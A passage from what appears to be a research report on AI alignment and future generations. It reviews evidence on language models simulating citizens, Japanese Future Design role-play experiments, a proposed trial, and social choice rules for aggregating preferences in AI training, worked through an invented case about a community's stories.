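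*Artificial Utopia* (2025) calls it an unsolved problem whether language models can represent a change in values at all, because their training data come from particular contemporary cultures. If a developer used its own model, that model would also have learned the values in the company's constitution already, so a simulated 2126 citizen's approval of that constitution would mean very little.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report in *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* that simulated agents discount future rewards more steeply than people do. If so, an AI proxy for future people would be less patient than the people it was supposed to correct. The finding comes from a review of earlier work and relies on *LLM economicus?* (2024), which compared several models with human subjects and found stronger discounting in the models. Only two of the nine models in that study passed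 all the competence tests.

Newer results don't agree. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found discount rates three to eight times *lower* than people's. They used a standard questionnaire about money now or later, which assumes that an amount A after D days is worth

A / (1 + kD)

today. A higher k means less patience. People had a k of about 0.013, at which $100 in 100 days is worth about $43 now. At a third to an eighth of that rate, it is worth about $70 to $86.

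The models' preference for later rewards was not always sensible. In another test, a small model could choose $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years. Even with a deadline of a few years, which only the smaller sum could meet, it chose the larger sum about half the time. The best commercial models avoided this mistake in at least 95 per cent of cases, so the problem may matter less for a developer that uses one of them.

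Instructions can also have the wrong effect. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) found that some models, including GPT-4o, discounted future rewards more when researchers told them to take a future-oriented perspective. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most of the models it tested did not follow the expected pattern when choosing between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. The 2025 claim is therefore too general, but the mixed results are no more reassuring. These tests also involved only small or moderate sums of money, and being willing to wait for $100 is different from caring about people in the next century.

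The best recent evidence on simulated citizens comes from South Korea. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models the profiles of 640 invented Koreans and asked eight policy questions for which they had real survey results. The models' answers differed from the survey results by 23 to 31 percentage points on average. When the survey showed that one demographic group supported a policy more than another, the main model identified the right group in only 49 of 110 comparisons. Its simulated citizens were also too alike. Two with the same sex, age, education and region chose the same pair of options almost half the time, compared with at most 8 per cent for real people.

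Jang and colleagues then recreated a 2017 public deliberation on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, using the records of 498 people who had answered its first survey. Among real participants with a preference, about 59 per cent wanted to finish the reactors both before and after the final three-day session. In the simulated debates, every model ended with a majority for stopping construction. The simulated participants changed their minds almost as much when they could not see one another's arguments. Deliberation therefore did not cause much of the change.

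The simulated answers in this experiment could be compared with real ones, but no such comparison is possible for people born in 2126. The models misrepresented living Koreans even when given their survey records, so they give us no reason to trust them about people whose circumstances are unknown. Training a model on a particular person's views may work better, but unborn people have no views to train on. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025), which trained models to represent specific individuals, also does not recommend them as substitutes for human accountability.

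Jang and colleagues see more promise in using simulated debates to find arguments, since their models produced varied reasons on both sides. They could not test whether real people would give the same reasons, but a person can judge an argument on its merits regardless of its source. If a model generates the argument that a recording might be the only way to save a ceremony after its last custodian dies, the council can consider it without believing that the model represents anyone.

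### A job for each candidate

A proxy can help frame the questions in a value elicitation exercise, take part as a participant, review the results, or delay a decision, but no candidate suits all four roles.

| Candidate | Most suitable job | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner | Reviewing results and delaying a release | Needs independence from the developer |
| Standing committee, as in Finland | Framing questions | Can be ignored |
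| Court or complaints panel | Delaying a decision after a complaint | Needs a living person to complain |
| Holders of reserved seats | Taking part and asking for a delay | Whoever selects them can control them |
| Young people | Taking part now and reviewing results later | Represent only the next few decades |
| Parents with extra votes | Voting, if the exercise uses votes | Represent only living children |
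| Mini-public | Framing questions or reviewing results | Has no mandate from future people |
| Language model | Suggesting questions and arguments | Should have no seat or vote |

Letting a proxy for future people frame the questions may matter more than giving the proxy a seat. Survey respondents usually see the question the developer chose, such as whether they would enjoy hearing the stories. The proxy could also ask whether they would still want the model to tell the stories if nobody could ever make them secret again. The Welsh commissioner's timetable is also worth copying. According to the BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*, the commissioner publishes a major report every five years, a year before an election, so parties can read it before they make promises. An AI developer could ask for a report before it drafts its rules.

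A delay is safer than a permanent veto because it limits how much harm a mistaken proxy can do. If the developer in the stories case had decided to let its model retell them, a reviewer might have postponed the release for six months and required a public answer to any objection. The reviewer should not be able to overrule the council's refusal, since outsiders could then use people not yet born as an excuse to take the stories. But a delay can do permanent harm, for example if the last custodian is dying and the council wants to record her. The reviewer should therefore have to explain whether delaying or going ahead would be harder to reverse.

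The proxy needs a fixed term, a budget the developer cannot cut, and a right to publish. Otherwise the developer can decline to appoint a successor, as Israel's parliament did.

### Do proxies just voice their own politics?

Anyone who speaks for people who can't contradict her will be tempted to claim that they agree with her. The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) opens with a foreword in the voice of an imagined ten-year-old from 2050, written by the same office that wrote the policies. The child thanks her elders for their difficult decisions and tells them, "Because you were bold, the air is clean."

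The office also takes sides in current disputes. It published a news release titled *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*, and before an announcement about the M4 motorway, the commissioner warned against taking Wales "backwards". These positions may be right. But people in 2060 could benefit from lower emissions or from medicines that AI helped to discover, so their interests alone don't show how many data centres Wales should build.

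People have also appealed to later generations in support of much worse causes. The futures researcher Kevin Jae quotes a Canadian member of parliament who, in a 1947 debate on Chinese immigration, spoke of a "solemn responsibility toward the generations that come after us" to keep the country white. That would appall many Canadians of later generations. Jae argues that people who try to speak for the future tend to project the present onto it, and that members of a later generation will disagree with each other just as we do.

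Leaving future people without a proxy isn't neutral, because then only the politics of the living count. This is a fair reason to appoint a proxy, but it doesn't make the proxy's claims more accurate. The developer can do more to improve accuracy by restricting what proxies may claim. Others can check a factual claim, such as that a released story cannot become secret again, but they can't check a claim that people in 2126 would vote for a particular policy. Proxies should therefore have to name the interest at stake, the evidence that the decision threatens it, and what would change their minds.

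Appointing two proxies who disagree would also make it harder for either to present her own opinion as the view of future people. In the stories case, one might argue for secrecy and the other for a recording under the people's control. The developer should not choose either proxy, and it should publish their advice so that others can see whether each ever reaches a conclusion her political allies dislike. If a proxy never does, others have good reason to treat her as an ordinary campaigner.

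## Experiments in which people play future generations

A developer could ask the ordinary participants in an exercise to speak as if they lived in a later year, instead of appointing a proxy. Researchers in Japan have tested this idea since 2014, first with students dividing money and then with residents planning their towns. Participants who took this role have usually made choices that favour later people more. But most of the trials were small, and nobody could check whether the people of 2050 would agree with those who played them.

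### What participants hear and do

The method comes from Future Design, a research movement that emerged in Japan in 2012 around the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo. *Future Design* (Saijo, 2020) argues that markets and elections serve only people alive today. Saijo wants institutions that bring out "futurability", his word for the happiness people can get from giving something up for later generations. His main tool is the imaginary future generation, a group of participants who deliberate as if they lived in a stated future year.

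Organisers may ask one member of a group to speak for future generations while the others speak for themselves, or they may ask the whole group to take that role. They can also have everyone discuss a question as themselves and then again as future people.

In a 2018 trial in Yahaba, a town of about 27,000 people in northern Japan, participants had to imagine being residents in 2048 with their current age, gender and social position, and then say what policies they would like the town to work on. Hiromitsu, Kitakaji and colleagues (2020), in *What do people say when they become “future people”?*, report that participants paid more attention to needs that every generation shares when they held discussions in this role. Keeping their present age is useful because a 70-year-old can describe daily life in 2048 without first having to imagine being 100.

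Some organisers prepare participants by asking them to judge the past. In one experiment, people read newspapers from 30 years earlier and wrote advice to the people of that time before playing people living 30 years in the future. The exercise reminds participants what it is like to live with other people's decisions.

### The first laboratory game

Yoshio Kamijo, Saijo and two colleagues ran the first test at Kochi University of Technology in 2014 and published it in 2017. They analysed the choices of 180 students in 60 groups of three, arranged in 12 chains of five. Each group had ten minutes to choose between two sums of money and agree how to share the one it chose. The first group in a chain could take 3,600 yen (option A) or 2,700 yen (option B). Both sums fell by 900 yen for the next group whenever a group took A, and stayed the same if it took B.

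| Group in the chain | Payment if every group takes A | Payment if every group takes B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3,600 yen | 2,700 yen |
| Second | 2,700 yen | 2,700 yen |
| Third | 1,800 yen | 2,700 yen |
| Fourth | 900 yen | 2,700 yen |
| Total | 9,000 yen | 10,800 yen |

Later groups could not reward or punish earlier ones, so a group that cared only about its own money would always take A. In seven of the chains, one member of each group drew a card with an instruction to negotiate for later groups, but still received a share of the present group's money. The instructions mentioned only "groups" and "subgroups", so participants were not told that the game was about generations.

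Of the 35 groups with a speaker for later groups, 21 (60 per cent) chose the sustainable option, B, compared with 7 of the 25 groups (28 per cent) without one. The speakers also persuaded ordinary members of their groups. Of the 67 whose final opinion the researchers could classify, 36 favoured B, compared with 21 of 75 members in the groups without a speaker. The difference appeared mainly in groups where at least one member had scored as less generous on a questionnaire. Where all three had scored as generous, about half the groups chose B whether or not they had a speaker.

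The sample was effectively smaller than 60 groups, because choices within a chain were not independent. Each group inherited the losses of earlier groups in its chain and could see their choices on a whiteboard. It is therefore safer to compare whole chains. The five chains without speakers averaged 1.4 sustainable choices out of five, and the seven with speakers averaged 3. If the speakers had no effect, dividing these 12 chains at random would still produce a gap at least that large about 5 per cent of the time. This is fair evidence that the speakers mattered, but it gives only a rough estimate of the size of their effect.

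A later Japanese experiment on public debt, which Saijo summarises, used more groups and a wider range of ages, and found a smaller effect. Teams of three chose between sharing the burden of the debt with future generations and postponing it for at least 30 years. Of the teams with a member speaking for future generations, 57 of 65 (88 per cent) chose to share the burden, compared with 60 of 83 (72 per cent) of the teams without one.

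In both experiments, the researchers had already decided that later people would benefit from more money or less debt, so participants only had to be willing to provide that benefit. The developer in the stories case has a harder problem because it doesn't know whether the people's later members will want the stories kept from outsiders. A role that makes participants more generous may not make them better at predicting what those later members will want.

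### Planning a town from the year 2060

Real planning is a closer test, since nobody tells participants which option future generations would prefer. Between November 2015 and March 2016, residents of Yahaba met every month to prepare a long-term vision for 2060, which the national government required of every municipality. The organisers formed four groups of five or six people. Two groups discussed the town as present residents and two as residents in 2060.

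The present groups wanted to shorten waiting lists for nurseries and improve care for the elderly. The future groups talked more about the town's natural and cultural assets and were more willing to change existing systems. Each present group then negotiated with a future group over a joint set of measures. More than half of the measures they chose came from the future groups.

This is encouraging because people who were speaking for themselves had to accept those measures. But there were only two negotiations, and the future groups' ideas may have been more attractive because a group that reasons from the standpoint of 2060 can ignore this year's budget.

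In 2017 the organisers gave the same people both roles. *Effects of Experiencing the Role of Imaginary Future Generations in Decision-Making* (Hara, Kitakaji and colleagues, 2019) describes three sessions on Yahaba's public buildings and housing. Participants spoke as themselves in January and as citizens of 2050 in February, when they wore a *happi* coat, a festival jacket, to remind them of the role. In March they could take either viewpoint, but had to give reasons for their proposals and advice to the next generation. Their average agreement that people today were responsible for the issues rose from 3.25 out of 5 in February to 4 in March.

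In March, participants who said they had thought from the present standpoint also tended to say they had thought from the future one, and 14 of the 20 who answered gave both statements the same score. Hara and colleagues conclude that one person can hold both viewpoints together. They may be right, but people who tend to agree with any statement on a questionnaire would produce the same pattern. The researchers also compared answers to more than 30 questions, so a few changes would probably have appeared by chance.

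Suita, a city of about 370,000 near Osaka, used the method in 2019 while preparing an environmental plan. The 28 participants, four of them city officials, met four times:

1. They imagined Suita in 2050 and assessed the draft plan as present residents.
2. They judged some of the city's past waste policies, then discussed 2050 again as people living in it.
3. Still in the role, they wrote a history of the years from 2020 to 2050, including the difficulties the city had overcome.
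4. They chose three priorities and sent them as a message to the officials of 2019.

While playing future generations, one group proposed charging residents for rubbish collection and spending the money on environmental research. Other groups wanted Suita to work with neighbouring cities. Participants also became more worried about what would happen if the city failed to act.

Researchers have also used the method to plan research programmes, which is closer to what an AI developer does. In *Designing research strategy and technology innovation for sustainability* (Hara, Miura and colleagues, 2023), 17 students and four academics at Osaka University discussed what their field should study over the next five years. Two groups discussed slag, a waste product of steelmaking, and two discussed chemical reactions in hot, pressurised water. After reviewing past research, the participants discussed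 the question again, this time playing people living in 2050, and their ideas and criteria for choosing projects changed.

Hara, Fuchigami and colleagues (2024) held five workshops with 26 company employees and students for *Compatible effects of adopting imaginary future generations and systems thinking*. They wanted to know whether people could stay in the role of future generations while drawing cause-and-effect diagrams, a more detached kind of work, and found that they could. A developer could use such diagrams to help participants work out how a chatbot's behavior might affect schools or families over several decades.

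The 2017 Yahaba trial, the Suita sessions and both university projects have the same weakness. Everyone spoke first as a member of the present generation and later as a member of a future one, and no comparison group discussed the question repeatedly without changing roles. People usually have more ideas at their third meeting than at their first, and they know one another better. The Suita researchers accepted that repeated discussion might explain some of their results.

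### Voting about shared resources

Voting can also protect later people in an experiment, without role-play. In 2014 Oliver Hauser and colleagues published an experiment in which five players share a pool of 100 units. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for the next generation of players. If they take more, the next generation gets nothing. When players decided separately, a greedy minority almost always destroyed the pool. When everyone voted and each player had to take the median amount, the pool usually survived.

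In Saijo's example, five players want to take 4, 5, 9, 14 and 20 units from a pool. If each decides alone, they take 52 in total and exhaust it. A binding vote limits each player to the median request, 9, so together they take at most 45. But the vote helps only if most players are already moderate and nobody can opt out of the result.

Voting did worse in a version of the Kochi game with 156 participants. The researchers combined the participants' votes in millions of simulated chains. The simulated groups chose the sustainable option only 9 per cent of the time when each participant had one vote, and 17 per cent of the time when each had a second vote to cast on behalf of future generations.

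Experiments with Demeny voting, which gives parents extra votes, were also disappointing. In one laboratory version, some participants had one vote, some had two, and those representing a future generation had none. The voters chose between a large reward for the present generation and an even split with the future one. Once other people had second votes, half of the single-vote participants who had supported the even split switched to the selfish option, perhaps because they felt somebody else was now looking after the future. The extra votes had no effect unless the instructions explicitly said they were for future generations.

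A survey of Japanese parents found a similar problem. Under ordinary voting, mothers of children below voting age were more willing than other parents to donate to an organisation that benefits future society. Under Demeny voting, this difference disappeared and the average donation fell. A developer that gives someone a formal vote for the future should therefore check whether the other participants become more selfish.

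### Results outside Japan

The Kochi game has had mixed results elsewhere. In Bangladesh, researchers recruited 252 people in Dhaka, the capital, and 252 in rural Bogra. In Dhaka, 29 per cent of groups with a future speaker chose the sustainable option, compared with 31 per cent of those without, so the speaker had no visible effect. In Bogra, the figures were 86 and 74 per cent. The researchers counted this as a success, but 252 people make at most 84 groups, and a simple comparison of so few groups has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, which is larger than the 12-point difference.

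Saijo and two colleagues then tried a stronger version, in which all three members of each group first chose as the next generation and made a request to the present one. They chose again as themselves, and voted if the two choices differed. In this version, 85 per cent of groups ended with the sustainable option. In *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021) adapted the procedure for people deciding alone and found that it made them about 16 per cent more likely to choose sustainably.

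Discussion seems to have much less effect when nobody is given a role. In Nepal, groups of three played the same game, and their choices hardly changed after they deliberated. Where they lived made more difference, with groups choosing the sustainable option 64 per cent of the time in the city and 84 per cent in the countryside.

*The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of the role so far, an online survey of 950 people in Taiwan in late 2021. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to imagine taking a time machine to 2050, write about what they found there, and return as representatives of future generations. For each of four versions of a carbon tax, these people were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely than the others to prefer the tax to the existing policy.

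Random assignment makes this better evidence than the town workshops. But the control group skipped the exercise, while the others wrote about topics such as air quality and changes in the environment, so the extra minutes spent thinking about pollution might have produced the effect without the time machine or the role. Supporting a tax in a survey also costs respondents nothing. Kuo and colleagues mention an earlier study in which the same kind of exercise did not make people more willing to donate to environmental organisations. The AI-written letters in Powdthavee and colleagues' experiment did not detectably raise donations either.

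People also care more about some future generations than others. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* describes two experiments, one with 1,393 people in arbitrary groups and the other with 1,781 people, comparing Japan and China. Participants chose more sustainably when later members of their own group would benefit, and more selfishly when outsiders would. In the stories case, 996 outsiders asked to speak for "the people of 2056" would probably picture their own descendants. Asking them to play future members of the community would be worse, because they know little about its customs and have no authority to speak for it.

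### Do participants mean it, and does it last?

People who volunteer for several evenings of role-play are unlikely to be typical. For the 2017 trial, the organisers invited 1,000 randomly chosen residents of Yahaba and took the first 26 who accepted. Only 20 answered the final questionnaire. Suita's 24 ordinary residents had all applied to take part. In a postal survey in Tokyo, people's wish to speak for generations not yet born depended on whether they had children or grandchildren, so volunteers may differ from other residents in this respect.

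Participants can also guess what the organisers hope to see. The researchers who ran the first Kochi game warned that Japanese students might have felt obliged to do what their professors wanted, which would have made the experiment overstate the effect. Participants also face pressure from each other. *Positive reputation for altruism toward future generations* reports that people who help future generations gain a good reputation, regardless of how much this disadvantages others alive now. Someone wearing a festival coat to represent the children of 2050 would find it awkward to argue for spending those children's money.

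Evidence that the change lasts is limited. Saijo cites interviews held six months after the first Yahaba workshops, in which residents said they still found themselves thinking like future people. He takes this as a sign that the effect is robust. But Hiromitsu and colleagues report that what seem to be the same interviews covered only two people, both of whom had spoken actively in the role.

The actions of Yahaba's residents are more persuasive evidence than their statements. After workshops in 2017, residents proposed raising the price of water, and the town collected 6 per cent more the next year with little opposition. But the town had been holding ordinary workshops about its water supply since 2008, and these had already convinced participants that a reliable supply costs money. Playing future generations may have helped, but nobody can separate its effect from that of nine years of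 earlier workshops.

The hardest problem is that nobody from 2050 can correct the participants who play people from that time. In one version of Hauser's game, the "next generation" are real participants who come to the laboratory about a week later. *Neural mechanisms underlying interindividual differences in intergenerational sustainable behavior* uses this design so that choices have real consequences for people who cannot respond. Researchers could ask those later participants whether they approved of the earlier group's choices. But a week is too short for people's values to change, and changing values are the main difficulty for AI.

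### A trial for AI values

Nobody appears to have published a trial of this method on the values of an AI model. The nearest examples use AI to help people discuss other topics. mySociety's *How can AI and civic tech build consensus for climate policy* describes a workshop in which a chatbot asks participants to consider future generations before they propose climate policies. In *Many futures, many voices* (EU Policy Lab, 2026), participants talked with AI-voiced characters from the future and said it was hard to design policies for people whose values were largely unknown.

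A developer could run a proper trial with existing methods, and it should choose a question that the general public may help to decide. The council has refused to let the model retell its people's stories, so the trial must not reopen that decision. But the developer may also hold old recordings of ceremonies whose community nobody has yet identified. The trial could compare a rule that lets the model use these recordings immediately with one that leaves them out for ten years while the developer looks for the community. The second rule is easier to reverse.

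The future year could be 2056, which is 30 years ahead, the same distance as in the 2018 Yahaba trial. Many participants can expect to live until then, which may make them take the role more seriously. *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021) found that players left more of a shared resource for the next generation when they had a 50 per cent chance of being in it themselves. The effect disappeared when the researchers played sounds of people chatting, possibly because the sounds suggested a crowd in which each person had little chance of benefiting. A trial set in 2126 would need to be tested separately.

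Participants would meet once, in groups of five, and the organisers would assign whole groups at random to one of three conditions.

| Condition | Ten minutes of writing | One hour of discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Life with AI today | As themselves |
| Long view | Life with AI in 2056 | As themselves |
| Future role | Life with AI in 2056 | As residents of 2056, at their present age |

Everyone would receive the same facts about the recordings. The long-view groups are the most important addition, because they think about 2056 for as long as the future-role groups do but don't pretend to live then. If both kinds of group voted the same way, the developer could drop the role-play and ask people to think about 2056.

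The main outcome would be a private vote between the two rules, which all participants would cast as themselves after the discussion. To give the vote a small real consequence, the developer could apply each person's choice to their own account for three months. A second vote should concern a case where waiting would harm later people, such as whether to pay now to record a language, with its elderly speakers' consent, or leave the decision for ten years. If participants in the future role preferred to wait in both cases, the role would have made them cautious but not more attentive to what later people might need.

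For the sample size, suppose that half of the long-view participants choose the reversible rule and that the role raises this to 61 per cent. The 11-point difference is the smallest effect that Kuo and colleagues found. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each condition needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.61 × 0.39) / 0.11²

or about 317 people, if they all decide independently. People who have just spent an hour talking do not. If the correlation between votes within a group is 0.2, the developer must multiply by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2, or 1.8. That makes about 571 people, or 115 groups of five, in each condition. The whole trial needs 345 groups and 1,725 people, and the organisers should recruit about 1,900 in case some do not come.

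This is many times larger than any of the town workshops, but it may still be too small. The Taiwanese control group did no exercise, so the difference between the role and the long view could well be less than 11 points. Detecting a difference half that size would take about four times as many people. A pilot with 30 groups would give a first estimate of how closely votes within a group agree, which the developer needs to know before it sets the final sample size.

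The organisers should invite people at random, pay them for their time and publish how many refused. They should repeat the vote six months later to see whether any change has lasted. An outside body should run the sessions, since participants may want to please the company whose product they are discussing. Similarly, Saijo's institute bars researchers who design a workshop from taking part in it or steering it, and requires them to let outsiders evaluate it. At the end, the organisers could ask participants what result they thought the researchers wanted, and check whether those who guessed correctly voted differently.

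A small forecasting test could partly make up for the absence of real future people. Before leaving, all participants would predict how the public will answer ten questions about AI in 2028, and the organisers would ask a new random sample those questions that year. If the future-role groups predicted no better than the others, the developer would have no reason to treat their statements about 2056 as knowledge of what people will want then.

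## Combining individual, group and future claims

The developer in the stories case now has 996 outsiders who would each gain a little, four members who would each lose a lot, a council that has refused, and some arguments on behalf of people not yet born. It has to turn all this into one rule for its model. A famous theorem does not rule out every fair method of doing so, although people often read it that way.

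### What Arrow's theorem rules out

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked how a group could turn its members' rankings of some options into a single ranking. As Conitzer and colleagues explain, he wanted a method that met these conditions:

1. It works whatever rankings people submit.
2. It produces a complete ranking without cycles, so the group never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.
3. If everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
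4. The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of C.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, only a dictatorship meets all four conditions. In a dictatorship, the group prefers whatever one particular person prefers, regardless of everyone else.

Designers usually respond by relaxing the fourth condition. This makes many methods available, but they can elect different winners from the same votes. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters rank three options. Four voters rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. The Borda count, which gives two points for a first place and one for a second, elects C with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant runoff removes C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. Ranked pairs, which compares the options two at a time and drops the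 narrowest majority when the results form a cycle, elects B.

Arrow's theorem applies only to choices among three or more options. If the developer in the stories case chooses only between allowing and refusing, majority voting meets all the theorem's conditions. The theorem becomes relevant once someone adds a compromise, such as having the model tell users whom to ask about the stories.

Arrow's theorem also applies only to rankings. The invented case includes units that measure how much each person gains or loses, so the developer can add up the gains and losses without violating the other conditions. The theorem does not determine who has standing or whose consent the developer needs. A council that can block the retelling of its own stories is not a dictator in Arrow's sense, because it has no control over other matters, such as how the model helps with homework.

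*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) is more pessimistic, and describes attempts to combine every possible set of preferences as "generally doomed to failure". One alternative it discusses is to keep only the comparisons on which everyone agrees. In the stories case, the developer would then have no ranking between allowing and refusing. The model would still have to do something when a user asked for a story, so whoever set its default behaviour would decide whether to allow it.

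### How training already combines preferences

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use social choice theory because developers already combine people's preferences, usually without consciously choosing a method. They expect a deliberate choice to be fairer, to win wider acceptance and to produce more accurate feedback on factual questions. In one of their proposals, several evaluators rank the same answers, and the developer merges the rankings using an openly chosen rule before training a reward model. The developer and its critics could then see and debate how much each evaluator's ranking counts.

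According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), ordinary training with the Bradley–Terry method applies the Borda count by default, given unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model. The Borda count ranks each answer by how often people prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative, which favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate.

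The Borda count is also sensitive to near-duplicates. Suppose that on a more evenly balanced question, 550 people prefer retelling a story to telling users whom to ask, and 450 prefer the reverse, so retelling wins. The developer then adds a slightly clumsier version of the "whom to ask" answer, which everyone ranks just below the original. Retelling now gets 1,100 points and the original "whom to ask" answer wins with 1,450, although nobody has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but the developer still has to decide what counts as close.

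Real reward models have a further problem because a single set of parameters must fit every comparison. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a simple reward model can score one answer above another that every rater prefers. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) is part of a growing effort to study what guarantees alignment methods can offer.

Comparisons also don't show how much people care. The four members would make the same choices whether they each lost 50 units from retelling or 500. At 50 they lose 200 in total, far less than the outsiders gain, but at 500 they lose 2,000, about twice the outsiders' gain. The total loss equals the gain when each member loses 249. Halpern and colleagues report that asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can, under certain conditions, reveal enough about the population to apply rules that depend on strength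 of preference.

Developers also have to generalise from some people's answers to some questions. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) proves that for yes/no questions, choosing the behaviour that agrees with the most answers in a random sample comes close to maximising agreement in the whole population, if the sample is large enough. The sample has to grow with the variety of behaviours the model could adopt, and halving the permitted error takes roughly four times as many answers.

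This is reassuring for majorities but not for very small groups. On a single yes/no question, about 9,600 randomly sampled answers usually give the population's split to within one percentage point. The four members are 0.4 per cent of the population, so an estimate within that margin could still be wrong about all of them. Qiu also treats individuals as interchangeable, which leaves no way to record that one answer is a council's decision. For questions with three or more outcomes, Qiu proves impossibility results similar to Arrow's.

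### The argument against adding up preferences

The best-known argument for adding up preferences comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that the preferences of each person and of the AI system are consistent enough to represent as numerical utilities. Suppose also that everyone agrees about the probabilities of events, and that the AI system prefers one option to another whenever every person does. Harsanyi's theorem implies that the AI system must then rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities.

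Harsanyi's theorem does not fix the weights, but he argued separately for equal weights by imagining someone who does not know which person she will turn out to be. In the stories case, she would have a 99.6 per cent chance of gaining 1 unit and a 0.4 per cent chance of losing 50. Her average gain would be about 0.8 units, so if she cared only about the average, she would allow the retelling.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects that the preferences developers collect are often not the ones Harsanyi had in mind. In its hypothetical example, most users say they would enjoy a model that could generate copyrighted short stories. Their answers are good evidence of what they would enjoy but poor evidence of what the model ought to do, and the copyright holders might deserve a veto. Similarly, the outsiders' 996 units in the stories case measure their enjoyment but do not show that they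 have a claim to the stories.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also questions whether we can compare gains and losses between people without a further moral argument. The invented case assumes we can, because it uses units of the same size for everyone. A real developer would have to justify measuring a custodian's grief and a stranger's mild amusement on the same scale.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* recommends setting standards for each kind of AI system through negotiation among the people affected, rather than by summing their preferences. If they cannot agree, the developer can consider what they would have agreed to, or let each group run its own system where this has little effect on others. But the outcome of a negotiation depends on what happens if it fails. The outsiders have no reason to settle if the model retells the stories until the two sides agree, while the members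 can take their time if it declines until then.

Later writers have extended and disputed this argument. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out that a ranking leaves out people's reasons. A member might give the same ranking whether she opposes retelling because it breaks an obligation to her ancestors or because the model's style irritates her. They propose "thick models of value", structured descriptions of values and shared norms that record what justifies them. These could help find a compromise if, for example, the members objected to who told the stories and not to outsiders hearing them. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical.

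Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, agree that developers should not aim at aggregated preferences, but they do not trust negotiation either, because parties who hold harmful values may endorse them through a fair process. Kazeev and Phan would rather fix some standards that no process can override.

### The stories case under six rules

| Rule | Calculation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of gains and losses | Outsiders gain 996; members lose 200 | Allow |
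| Majority vote | 996 to 4 | Allow |
| Product of well-being, with everyone starting at 100 | Allowing multiplies the product by 1.01^996 × 0.5^4, or about 1,260 | Allow |
| A random person decides | 99.6 per cent chance of an outsider | Almost certainly allow |
| Protect the worst-off | Worst result is −50 if allowed, 0 if refused | Refuse |
| Consent of the people | The council has refused | Refuse |

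Halpern and colleagues mention multiplying people's utilities as a way to favour equality. If one option gives everyone 2 units and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1, the sums are the same but the product is higher for the equal option. But multiplying doesn't protect the four members, because a 1 per cent gain in utility for each of nearly a thousand people outweighs four people each losing half of theirs.

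Protecting the worst-off helps the members, but this rule ignores how much everyone else gains. It would still forbid the retelling if each member lost 1 unit and each outsider gained 1,000. The consent rule also forbids the retelling here, but for a different reason, and the two rules can lead to different results. If the council licensed the stories to pay for a school and one member still lost 50 units, the consent rule could permit the retelling, while the worst-off rule would forbid it.

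The rules also differ in how easily people can manipulate them by lying. Under the sum, the four members could reverse the result by claiming to lose 250 units each, and the outsiders could reverse it again by claiming to gain 2 each. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that using the median rating instead of the average can remove this incentive to exaggerate. But the median person in the stories case is an outsider who gains 1 unit, so the median would favor the outsiders however much the members lose.

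*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) gives letting one randomly chosen person decide as a key example of a rule under which nobody gains by lying. This would not help the members much either. If the model drew a new person for each request, it would decline about one request in 250 and would soon tell the story to many people.

### Adding later generations

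Suppose the developer also counts three future generations, each with four members and 996 outsiders, and with the same losses and gains per person as today. Across all four generations, outsiders gain 3,984 units and members lose 800. The gains are still about five times the losses, so adding them up leads to the same decision, as does a vote of 3,984 to 16. Counting future individuals doesn't by itself protect a group, because it adds outsiders in the same proportion as members.

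The verdict can change if the losses last longer than the gains. For example, outsiders may enjoy the stories mainly as a novelty, so that only the present generation of outsiders gains, while every generation of the people grows up unable to restrict the stories.

| Generations counted | Outsiders' total gain | Members' total loss | Members' total loss, discounted at 3 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
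| 1 | 996 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 996 | 400 | 282 |
| 3 | 996 | 600 | 316 |
| 4 | 996 | 800 | 330 |
| 5 | 996 | 1,000 | 336 |

Without discounting, the losses overtake the gain at the fifth generation, and the sum then favours refusing. If a generation lasts 30 years, discounting at 3 per cent a year makes each generation's loss count for only 41 per cent of the one before. The total can then never exceed

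200 / (1 − 1/1.03^30),

or about 340, so the verdict never changes. It changes eventually at any rate below about 0.75 per cent. A developer that rejected discounting for time alone, and allowed only for a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, would find that the losses overtook the gain at the sixth generation.

A developer that relies on the sum can therefore get either verdict by changing the discount rate or its guess about how long the outsiders' enjoyment lasts, and surveys of living people cannot settle which rate or duration is right.

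The erosion of a custom also reduces the loss counted in the sum. Suppose each generation of the people minds the retelling half as much as the last, because the model has made the restriction seem pointless. The members' total loss would then never reach 400, even without discounting, and the sum would always come out in favour of the retelling.

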